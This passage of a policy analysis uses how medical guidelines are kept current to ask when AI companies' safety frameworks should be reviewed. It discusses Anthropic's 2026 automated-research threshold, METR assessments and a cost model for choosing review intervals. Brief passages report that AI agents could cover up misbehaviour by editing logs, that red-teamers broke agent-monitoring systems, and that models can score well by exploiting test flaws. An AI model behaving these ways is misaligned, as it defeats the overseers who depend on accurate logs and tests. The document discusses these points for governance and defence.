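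The team's priorities for whole reviews matched the actual changes in seven of nine cases. Three of the four high-priority reviews changed in substance, and neither of the low-priority ones did. The sample is small, and the same team made the predictions and later judged whether they had come true.

The one poor match concerned severe heartburn. RAND had rated one conclusion, that surgery and drugs worked about equally well, as still valid, but the full update found that surgery relieved symptoms better. Part of the new evidence appeared after RAND's search, so a check that is accurate when done can be wrong a year later.

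New evidence does not always change a guideline's recommendations. Oxman and colleagues report that the Ontario cancer guideline programme found 80 pieces of new evidence in one year, of which only 19 contributed to a changed recommendation.

### What shorter searches miss

A full search requires a lot of reading. In the Spanish study of 113 recommendations, it returned 39,136 references. Of these, 951 were on the right topic and had a suitable design, and 668 of those were relevant to the sampled recommendations. Only 69 were "key" references, meaning studies that could trigger an update. The project took 43 people about 1,170 hours, and nearly half of that time was spent on the first round of sorting.

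The team then tested two shortcuts against the full search. The first used as few search terms as possible and a filter for treatment trials, with the full search used for questions that did not suit this approach. The second searched PLUS, a database at McMaster University in Canada that holds only studies its staff have assessed for quality.

| Search | References to sort | Key references found | Outdated recommendations found | Hours to design and run the search |
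|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 39,136 | 69 | 25 | 279 |
| Restricted | 12,486 | 62 (90%) | 22 (88%) | 174 |
| PLUS | 4,486 | 18 (26%) | 10 (40%) | 28 |

The restricted search cut the reading by about two thirds but missed three outdated recommendations. Some misses came from mistakes in the search design, which a second person might have caught. A looser filter produced about 40,000 references, more than the full search, and found just one more key reference.

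For the questions that suited the restricted search, searching separately for each one found 25 of 46 key references. Pooling the results for a whole guideline raised this to 39, because evidence relevant to one recommendation often turned up in a search about another. Anyone who assigns each provision of a document to a different person could miss such evidence.

PLUS did badly mostly because it does not cover enough journals. Of the 51 key references it missed, 41 came from journals outside the database, and few of those journals were among the most influential in their fields. This is evidence against searching about ten journals, as Ottawa and RAND do, because they would probably have missed many of the Spanish key references too. But the Spanish team counted studies that only changed how confident doctors could be in the advice, and Gartlehner's team found that a limited search missed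 nothing important.

*Surveillance search techniques identified the need to update systematic reviews* (2008) reports that, across 77 reviews, none of five search approaches consistently found most of the important new evidence. Combining different searches is one way to miss less of it. In related work at Ottawa, the best pair combined a subject search with a tool that finds articles similar to a review's largest and newest trials, and it left a median of only 71 new records to read per review.

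### Human and automated screening

Sorting references takes a lot of time, which makes it a good candidate for automation. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) listed early tools that use machine learning to find studies and extract data, and projects that share the work among volunteers. Language models can also sort references, but their error rates are hard to judge without human error rates for comparison.

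People make many errors when they screen studies. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 participants made nearly 25,000 decisions about 2,000 abstracts. A person working alone missed 13% of the relevant studies and wrongly kept 21% of the irrelevant ones. Two people missed only 3% but wrongly kept 31%.

If those rates applied to the Spanish search, one reviewer would miss nearly 130 of the 951 suitable references and pass on about 7,900 unsuitable ones. Two reviewers would miss about 25 and pass on about 12,000. Adding the second reviewer would recover roughly a hundred suitable references, but somebody would have to read 4,000 more papers in full.

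An automated screener that missed 5% of relevant studies would therefore do better than one person and worse than two. Running the same model twice might not match two people, because two runs are more likely to overlook the same paper. The two human reviewers together missed 3% of the relevant studies, close to the 2% or so expected if their errors had been completely independent.

### Deciding whether to update

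A team may find important new studies and still have good reason to leave a review alone. Garner and colleagues, an international panel of researchers, editors and guideline developers, proposed a checklist with three steps:

1. Check that the question still matters, that people use the review and that its methods were sound.
2. Look for new studies, new information about old studies, and better methods of analysis.
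3. Judge whether any of these would change the findings or the review's credibility enough to justify the work.

Many reviews drop out at the first step. For example, a review of rehydration salts for children with diarrhoea helped persuade the World Health Organization to recommend a new formula. Countries worldwide had since accepted the formula, so the panel no longer considered the question current.

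The Ottawa and RAND methods look for changed conclusions, but under the credibility test a review can need updating even when its conclusions stay the same. One review had found that mass treatment for worms had little or no effect, and a later trial of two million children had the same result. The reviewers still added the trial, because readers would have distrusted a review that left it out.

The panel wrote that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" for deciding when to update. Cochrane had reached the same view through experience. It first aimed to update its reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority.

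England's NICE has a similar problem with more than 350 guidelines. NICE's *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate* describes checks for evidence that contradicts, reinforces or clarifies a recommendation. Staff also look for new treatments and for changes in policy, law or costs. Under the scheme NICE introduced in 2013, which alternated quick and thorough checks every two years, a check could end in several ways, according to NICE's *Decisions about whether an update is needed*:

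- a substantial update through the usual process
- a rapid update
- no update until the next scheduled check
- no update now, but an earlier next check, for example because a crucial study is about to appear
- a move to a "static list" of guidelines

During the pandemic, set events could prompt NICE to update its COVID-19 advice at any time. McFarlane and colleagues found that small corrections also often followed feedback from users soon after publication. Such feedback takes almost no effort to collect, but it mostly reveals unclear wording and errors of detail.

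NICE does not want to act on every signal. In an older version of its manual, it warned that frequent changes would make recommendations difficult to put into practice, so staff had to weigh new evidence against the need for stability. In October 2025, NICE moved its instructions for checking whether guidelines need updating from the guidelines manual to a single guide for all its guidance.

### Defining signals in advance

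The Ottawa researchers fixed their criteria before they looked at the new trials, which makes it harder for a reviewer who dislikes a result to decide afterwards that it doesn't count. Someone still has to judge whether a treatment has gone from "possibly" to "definitely" effective, but because the criteria are written down, a critic can see which rule the reviewer applied.

Reviewers also need specific conclusions to check against new evidence. Ahmadzai's team assessed each conclusion separately, which was difficult when the original reports were vague. Some summaries contained no clear conclusion, so staff had to search the full text for one. Others listed results and left the experts to draw their own conclusions. An AI safety framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards would be hard to assess for the same reason.

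Finally, some evidence should lead straight to a change, while other evidence should only prompt a closer look. The Spanish team's protocol, *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2013), separated key references from "relevant" ones, which a panel would consider during an update but which would not trigger one. RAND's "possibly out of date" rating works best as a prompt to look again, since most of the conclusions given that rating survived the full update.

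People applying such a distinction may still disagree about individual studies, so a team also needs to decide in advance whose opinion counts. In later work on a pregnancy guideline, Martínez García and colleagues narrowed 9,710 references to 289 relevant ones and asked participants which could trigger an update. Of these, 184 were chosen by at least one participant, but only 31 by two or more.

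## Which signals should force early review of an AI safety document

Medical teams mostly watch for published studies that contradict their advice. Evidence that an AI safety document needs changing may instead come from a test score, an incident log, a new law or a rival's policy, and the company that wrote the document often holds that evidence privately. Existing trigger clauses leave the decision to review mostly to judgement. They would work better if companies decided beforehand which observations trigger a review, at what threshold, and how soon the review must follow, as the Ottawa researchers did for systematic reviews.

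### Thresholds crossed or no longer ruled out

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company may only need to follow the document as written. A review is still worthwhile, because the company chose the safeguards before any model needed them. But the more useful warning usually comes earlier, when staff can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and adopted stronger protections without having established that the model needed them.

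The company's own testers see this first. Outside evaluators have less time and depend on what the company gives them. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

A sensible trigger for early review is the first time a company replaces a test with opinion, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 employees about automated research. Outsiders can see this change in a published report. The review should finish before the company releases the model or uses it widely in-house, because stronger safeguards added later don't cover the months when the model ran without them.

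False alarms arise when a test is easier than the threshold it stands for. For example, a model that can do eight-hour tasks may still be far from replacing a researcher. In that case, the company could reasonably review the threshold, keep it, and write a harder test.

### Tests that models saturate

A test that is too hard for current models can saturate within months, with scores too close to the top to tell models apart. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that had based a threshold on ARC-AGI-3 at launch would have needed a new test eight months later, before its first annual review.

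The 100% came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, while the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which can therefore still measure improvement. A safety team should probably use the higher score, because customers and attackers also adapt their tools to a model. But it should first read some of the successful attempts, since a model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the test or by having seen the answers in training.

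A test can stop being useful long before any model gets full marks. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was near the limit of what METR could measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 15% to 95%.

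In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the abilities most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

A company should not wait for a model to score 100% on a test before replacing the test. Before each round of testing, staff can ask which score would change their decision. If no possible score would, they should replace the test before using it to clear another model. Saturation matters much less when the document does not rely on the test, so a company whose framework never mentions ARC-AGI-3 can just note the result.

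### Evidence that progress has sped up

Faster AI progress shortens the time for which a whole framework is likely to stay right, even though it does not make any particular sentence wrong. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a six-month review interval covers as much change as a yearly one did before.

The usual evidence that AI progress has sped up is a broad index of test scores rising more steeply. Companies see this first because they have models the public does not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once in the spring and otherwise kept its usual pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Even well-informed outsiders had expected much less. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had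 predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Test scores also lag behind events, because the research that produced a model is over by the time anyone tests it. Staff productivity should move earlier. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much earlier with a simple model:

1. AI improves through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
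2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so by now the necessary rise may be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold rise. On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only about 20–40%. A company that tracks productivity could therefore get a warning well before the scores show a doubling.

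Productivity figures also produce more false alarms. Thomas Kwa wrote a post on the forum LessWrong about what Anthropic's rising code output implies for its research. One commenter described a team that used easier coding to test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Another calculated that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half is fixed work that AI can't help with, the researcher could at most double the work done, even if coding took no time.

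An estimated speed-up of 1.5 times seems a reasonable trigger for an early review, provided the estimate is based on test scores and not on productivity alone. The review could follow within a month and should start with the document's dates and forecasts. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that waiting for a confirmed doubling would waste the warning.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold in 2026

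In November 2025 Anthropic first warned that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its thresholds. On 10 February 2026 it repeated the warning on its policy page and published its promised sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold. It reworded the new one in April and again in July, when it made clear that a steady trend would not count. Anthropic explained that such a trend would be no reason to expect further acceleration, the danger the threshold is meant to catch. That is a fair reason, but the change made the threshold harder to meet while the company was getting closer to it, and a company that does this should expect suspicion.

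In its 8 May review of the first Risk Report, METR noted that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but not the possibility that AI would greatly speed research up before then. It also asked for more early-warning indicators. This proved to be the most useful outside criticism of the year, because the decision in November was about speed.

METR's own tests suggested otherwise for a while. In June it judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, supported by a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. The same month, Anthropic cited internal data as evidence that AI was close to being able to improve itself, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development*.

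Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August and described the company as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

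METR, which saw both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's early indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

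The same day, METR published its own estimate after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

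That estimate is too uncertain for a confident yes or no on whether the true figure is above two. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above two is between 35% and 55%, depending on whether the curve is centred on 1.9 or on the middle of the interval. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes.

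Anthropic's threshold is met only if progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, as well as twice the fastest earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be nearly 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, so on this reading METR's central figures fall short. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was writing for herself, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

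Readers cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

Anthropic's decision appeared in a document for investors, the prospectus for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement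 in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. But the consequences are unclear, because outside review is compulsory for Risk Reports that cover a model over the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but does not yet have a model that has, so the compulsory review would not apply. In the prospectus, it said that it was still "evaluating the implications".

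The earliest signal was the difficulty of ruling out the threshold. Anthropic was the first to notice it and act on it, by publishing more analysis and changing the wording. Nine months passed between the February note and the November decision, although METR's estimate suggests that the acceleration was already under way in February. The company probably could not have measured it then, with only about four months of faster progress as evidence.

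A fixed schedule would have done better in one respect. Risk Reports must appear every three to six months, so the second was due by 24 August, and that deadline led to a written estimate close to two, at least privately, ten days earlier. But the deadline did not change how Anthropic described the number to the public, and it took an outsider with access to show the difference. A yearly review counted from the February rewrite would have come more than three months after the November decision. The best arrangement for this case would have been a report every six months plus an outside review that began as soon as Anthropic's estimate passed 1.5.

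### Safeguard failures and serious incidents

An incident is often the first proof that a safeguard described in a document does not work. Security staff, customers or victims may notice the incident first, but sometimes nobody does. An eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters went unnoticed at first, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is.

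Whether an incident triggers early review should depend on what failed, not on how much harm followed. If a safeguard was off for months and nobody exploited it, the company was lucky, but the framework that relied on it still overstated the company's protection. Anthropic generally reports such departures from its stated practices only in the next Risk Report, which can be six months away.

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing a failure during its own evaluations. Four weeks is a reasonable limit for starting a review after a serious incident. A company should stop the immediate problem sooner, and may need longer to finish the new text. Outside investigations take longer still. METR's *Updates*, its list of its own work, dates its president's written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident to 30 September.

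Most security incidents should not lead to an early review. METR had two in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies face attempts like these all the time, and a team that reviewed its framework after each one would soon stop taking the reviews seriously. Logging them is still useful, because repeated small failures of the same safeguard may add up to a serious problem.

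Missed signals could become more common. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, so the tools that record what they do need as much protection as other critical security systems. If an AI agent can edit the log, a month with no recorded incidents is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Risks and uses the document omits

Outside researchers, customers and staff from other teams are more likely than authors to notice what a document leaves out. In January 2025, for example, METR argued that testing models before public release was not an adequate way to manage their risks, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Any framework built around release dates omitted that internal use. Anthropic's Risk Reports must now cover at least any internal model that does large-scale research without human help.

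People can imagine new risks faster than any company can assess them, so this signal needs a stricter test than the others. The test could require both a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen and a current model that can already do one of the harder steps. Hacking met both conditions in February 2026, with Opus 4.6. When a risk meets both, the company should add a provision within weeks. A risk that meets only the first can wait for the next scheduled review, as long as someone records it. Anthropic dropped its public watch list in the same month, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether such risks are being recorded.

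A new use of an existing model is an easier signal to define. The team that connects a model to a payment system or a laboratory knows when it will do so, and can check beforehand whether the framework's tests assumed a different use.

### Changes in law, science and other developers' conduct

New laws are the easiest signal to see because they are public and usually take effect months after they pass. The amended RAISE Act takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027, so large developers should already have compared their frameworks with it. If a framework does not meet one of the act's duties, it must be revised by that date. A bill alone does not require a revision, because legislators drop many bills and change most of the others. Even enacted deadlines can move. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

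Scientific results are harder to judge. A finding matters when it undermines a test or safeguard that the document depends on, even if researchers made it at another company. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Any developer that relies on similar monitoring could try the published attacks within a few weeks. If the attacks fail, the developer has lost little by checking a finding that turned out not to apply to it.

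Other developers' actions can be a reason to tighten a framework. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. The company needs strong evidence that the safeguard is better, and it might get that evidence only if the competitor publishes it.

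Treating a competitor's loosened framework the same way is risky. A company under commercial pressure will find plenty of weaker policies to point to, and if each one prompts a review, standards across companies may fall together. It is better to note the change and discuss it at the next scheduled review.

### Who may call a review

In most companies, the people who wrote the framework decide when to reopen it, even though they have reasons to wait. Companies can reduce this conflict of interest by letting any one of several people or bodies trigger a review, so that no single reluctant person can prevent one. Anthropic has a similar rule for redactions. The chief executive, the safety officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each judge that a Risk Report leaves out too much. Anthropic also shows the full text to at least 200 employees, who can object.

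The Trust's present power to request outside reviews is narrower, because it covers Risk Reports but not the policy itself. The Trust also has influence through the board, since under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, but replacing directors is a much more drastic step than requesting a review. Under the same filing, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which he sees as a body for good governance and not specifically for AI safety.

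Outside evaluators are more likely to notice a problem that insiders have got used to, but they depend on the company for access and may also need its permission to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the review of 5 November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

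METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which helps its independence. But it needs the company's permission to do another, and an evaluator in that position may hesitate to force an unwelcome review. It might work best to let the evaluator require the company to review a named provision and reply publicly within 30 days, without letting the evaluator decide the outcome.

Regulators see the least of a company's private data, but their orders are the hardest to refuse. They could order a review after a public event, such as a reported incident, without having to assess that data. For a dispute like the one over Anthropic's pace of research, they would need the data. Mowshowitz supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for it.

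The table sorts the main signals by what should follow. Only a text that is already wrong or incomplete needs a revision straight away.

| Signal | What should follow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold | Review | The threshold may be right, but nobody has yet tried its safeguards on a model that needs them |
| Staff can no longer show that a model is below a threshold | Review | The fault may lie in the test, the threshold or neither |
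| Models saturate a test that the document relies on | Revision | The next model will get the same score whatever it can do |
| Models saturate a test that the document does not use | Note | No provision depends on it |
| Test scores suggest that progress is at least 1.5 times as fast | Review | Dates and forecasts in the text may be too generous, but estimates are uncertain |
| Staff report higher productivity or write more code | Note | This is an early clue that often overstates the effect on research |
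| A safeguard was off or failed, even without harm | Review | The company has to find out whether the text or the practice was at fault |
| An attack fails or reaches nothing sensitive | Note | Such attempts are constant, though a pattern would justify a review |
| A current model can already help to cause a harm that the document omits | Revision | Staff have no rule to follow |
| Someone describes a new risk that no current model can contribute to | Note | There are too many to review each one at once |
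| A new law imposes a duty that the document does not meet | Revision | The company will be in breach on a known date |
| Researchers break a type of safeguard that the document relies on | Review | The company can test quickly whether its own version is affected |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | Review | The old standard may no longer be the best that is practical |
| A competitor loosens its framework | Note | An immediate review would invite the company to follow |

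## What frequent review costs and how to choose an interval

Every review takes time from people who could be doing other safety work, and the quality of reviews can fall when they are too close together. Anthropic came to this view after a year of testing its models every three months.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It warned that serious tests "may be very time consuming", because staff would probably have to fine-tune a model to see what it could really do.

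Anthropic also designed the tests to give an early warning. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so a model that just set off a warning would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore reach almost four times that level by the next test and still not be dangerous.

In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six. It said the extra days had let staff get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Under the three-month schedule, teams had put frequent testing ahead of thoroughness and better methods. Anthropic also found that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These techniques usually raise a model's score, so a hurried test can make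 a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low.

Whether six months was safe depends on how fast models were improving. Anthropic later put normal progress at about 35-fold a year, counting improvements made after training. At that pace a model improves about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six, which uses up almost the whole sixfold buffer. Without the improvements after training, the six-month figure is 3.4-fold. But in the same revision that lengthened the interval between tests, the company dropped the buffer because it could not predict with confidence how large the buffer really was.

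The time outside reviewers need also limits how often a company can usefully report. METR published its reviews of the automated-research sections in Anthropic's two Risk Reports about ten and twelve weeks after the reports came out. If Anthropic published every three months, the shortest interval its policy allows, each review would come out just as the next report replaced the one it covered. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days under the formal review process in version 3.4, which would shorten the delay.

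### What living guidelines take to run

Medical teams have measured the work of frequent updating more carefully. Staff on Australia's stroke guidelines consider about 350 abstracts a month on 96 topics, which takes about 16 hours, according to *Feasibility of national living guideline methods* (Hill, English and colleagues, 2022). *Can 'living' guidelines be made, and if so, will they be used?* (Hibbert, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project had five staff filling 2.5 full-time posts, 108 volunteer clinical experts and 35 people with personal experience of stroke. If 2.5 posts come to about 400 hours a month, reading abstracts takes roughly 4% of the paid time. Only 2.4% of the abstracts, or about eight a month, led to a study being included in the guidelines.

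Total reading time also stays about the same however often a team reviews. For the Spanish pregnancy guideline, Martínez García and colleagues found 9,710 references in a first round that covered 32 months, and 2,160 and 2,010 in two later rounds that covered six months each. That is about 300 references a month in the first round and 335 to 360 in the later ones. More frequent rounds add to the work that a team repeats each time, such as gathering experts, holding meetings and approving changes.

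People are often the scarcest resource. The Spanish team invited all 20 people who wrote the original guideline, but only five agreed to help. The team then had to contact 30 more people, and some of those who joined withdrew, probably because of the workload.

*How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* reports that the Australian stroke team asked its experts how often to search for and review evidence on particular topics. In 57 assessments, the experts chose monthly only three times and yearly 17 times. Some said that adding every small trial was a lot of work for little change, while others preferred frequent small batches to a rare large one. The team still searches monthly but now consults the experts every six months, with a fast track for evidence that clearly affects the advice.

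Weekly updating needs a much larger team. *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) covers the taskforce's first five months. By the end of that period, the taskforce had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, had held 89 panel meetings and had published 66 recommendations. This works out at three to four weeks of one person's paid time per recommendation, not counting the volunteers on the panels. The figure includes setting up the taskforce and revising earlier advice, so an established team might need less.

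The taskforce published a new version every week in that period, and most participants who answered its surveys were satisfied. But five months in, a contributor said people were still working until midnight. Many staff had come on loan from other jobs for three to six months, and when some had to go back, the team lost their skills.

The work also varies a lot between projects. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) reports that review authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month on six pilot reviews. In *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, over half of the stroke guideline's developers who answered a survey said the living approach had increased their workload, while four said it had fallen because each update was smaller. Developers also wanted the work to be more predictable.

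### Why teams fell behind

Many living documents stop being updated without notice. *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examines the status of 25 reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, and only four had been updated more than once. Six had a stated schedule of updates every four to six months, and only one kept to it. The 16 treatment and prevention reviews that were still officially living had dealt with 118 trials, but not with another 119 that appeared eligible.

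Six authors described what had gone wrong. Funding ended, clinicians returned to their normal work, and screening the search results was a burden. Publication had also slowed. Cochrane had published almost every version submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Some authors thought their conclusions were still right but had no easy way to tell readers that.

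The problem extended beyond Cochrane. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* cites a survey of 76 living reviews. Among those with a set schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none carried a retirement notice.

*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting guide, gives settled evidence, fading interest and a lack of expected new studies as reasons to stop updating a review. When the Australian COVID-19 taskforce lost its government funding in late 2022, it kept updating its guidelines but began adding evidence only where this was likely to change the direction or certainty of its advice, according to White, Turner and colleagues (2024) in *Living methods for living guidelines*. They doubted that the cuts had made the guidelines less reliable,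 although they were judging their own work.

A review schedule that a team cannot keep is worse than a less frequent one that it can keep, because it misleads readers. A large AI company has more money than a university research group, but it can also run short of the right people, as Anthropic's hurried tests suggest.

### The inspection model

Maintenance engineers face a similar choice with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a backup generator. If they inspect it too often they waste money, and if they inspect it too rarely it may be broken when they need it. The standard way to choose an interval needs three quantities:

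- *c* is the cost of one review. It should include only costs that recur with every review, such as meetings and approvals, and leave out reading that the team would have to do anyway.
- *d* is the cost of relying on an outdated document for a year.
- *λ* (lambda) is the obsolescence rate, which the simplest version of the model treats as constant.

Suppose a company reviews its document every *T* years, and that each review finds and fixes any failure. It holds 1/*T* reviews a year, which cost *c*/*T*. The chance that the document goes out of date between two reviews is about *λT*. When that happens, it happens on average halfway through, so the document stays wrong for *T*/2 years. The document is therefore out of date for a share *λT*/2 of the time, which costs *dλT*/2 a year. The total yearly cost is about:

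*c*/*T* + *dλT*/2

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*dλ*))

Because of the square root, the best interval halves only when documents go out of date four times as fast. If they go out of date twice as fast, it shrinks by 29%, because the company also has to pay for the extra reviews. Cutting the cost of a review to a quarter would also halve the best interval.

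### Working out an interval

Few companies could put a price on an outdated safety rule, but the formula uses only the ratio *c*/*d*, which is the time an outdated document would take to do as much damage as one review costs. Suppose this is one month, or 1/12 of a year.

Clinical guidelines at NICE had a median lifetime of five years, so *λ* is 0.69/5, or about 0.14 a year. The best interval is √(2 × (1/12)/0.14), or about 1.1 years. The first versions of AI frameworks had a median of 484 days before replacement, which gives a *λ* of about 0.52 and a best interval of about 0.56 years, or just under seven months. The AI documents went out of date nearly four times as fast, and the best interval is about half as long. (This treats the date of replacement as the date when the document stopped being right, which is only a rough guide.)

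The simple formula slightly exaggerates the harm of waiting, because a document that is already out of date cannot go out of date again. The exact share of time out of date is 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*), and the best interval is the one for which:

1 − (1 + *λT*)e^(−*λT*) = *λc*/*d*

This equation has no neat solution, but a spreadsheet can find *T* by trial and error. If *c* is larger than *d*/*λ*, no interval satisfies the equation and reviews are not worth doing. A corrected document stays right for 1/*λ* years on average, so a review prevents at most *d*/*λ* of harm on average, which is less than it costs.

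The table compares the simple and exact answers for several costs of being wrong.

| One review costs as much as | NICE guideline: simple | NICE guideline: exact | AI framework: simple | AI framework: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of an outdated document | 22.8 months | 25.1 months | 11.7 months | 14.4 months |
| One month | 13.2 months | 13.9 months | 6.8 months | 7.5 months |
| One week | 6.3 months | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

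The two answers are close for short intervals, but for an AI framework in the top row, the simple formula gives a review date almost three months too early.

The harm an outdated document does matters at least as much as how quickly it goes out of date. If using an outdated guideline for a week does as much harm as a review costs, the guideline needs checking more often than an AI framework that would take a month to do that much harm. A company can also apply the formula to parts of a document. If its testing rules go out of date four times as fast as its committee rules and do four times as much harm when wrong, they need review four times as often.

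It may be easier to choose an interval first and then check whether the cost it implies is believable. These figures again use the AI framework lifetime.

| Review interval | Share of time out of date | Best choice if one review costs as much as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 5 days of an outdated framework |
| 6 months | 12% | 20 days |
| 12 months | 22% | 68 days |
| 24 months | 38% | 196 days |

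On these figures, Microsoft's move from reviews every six months to every twelve would make sense if the harm a review did to its other work equalled the harm from about ten weeks with an outdated framework. Reviewing every six months would make sense if the equivalent were about three weeks. Microsoft may never have thought about it this way, but its staff could say which figure seems closer.

The company does not need a precise answer. Under the simple formula, an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%, and a company would choose an interval that far off only if its estimate of *c*/*d* were wrong by a factor of four.

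### One document in ten

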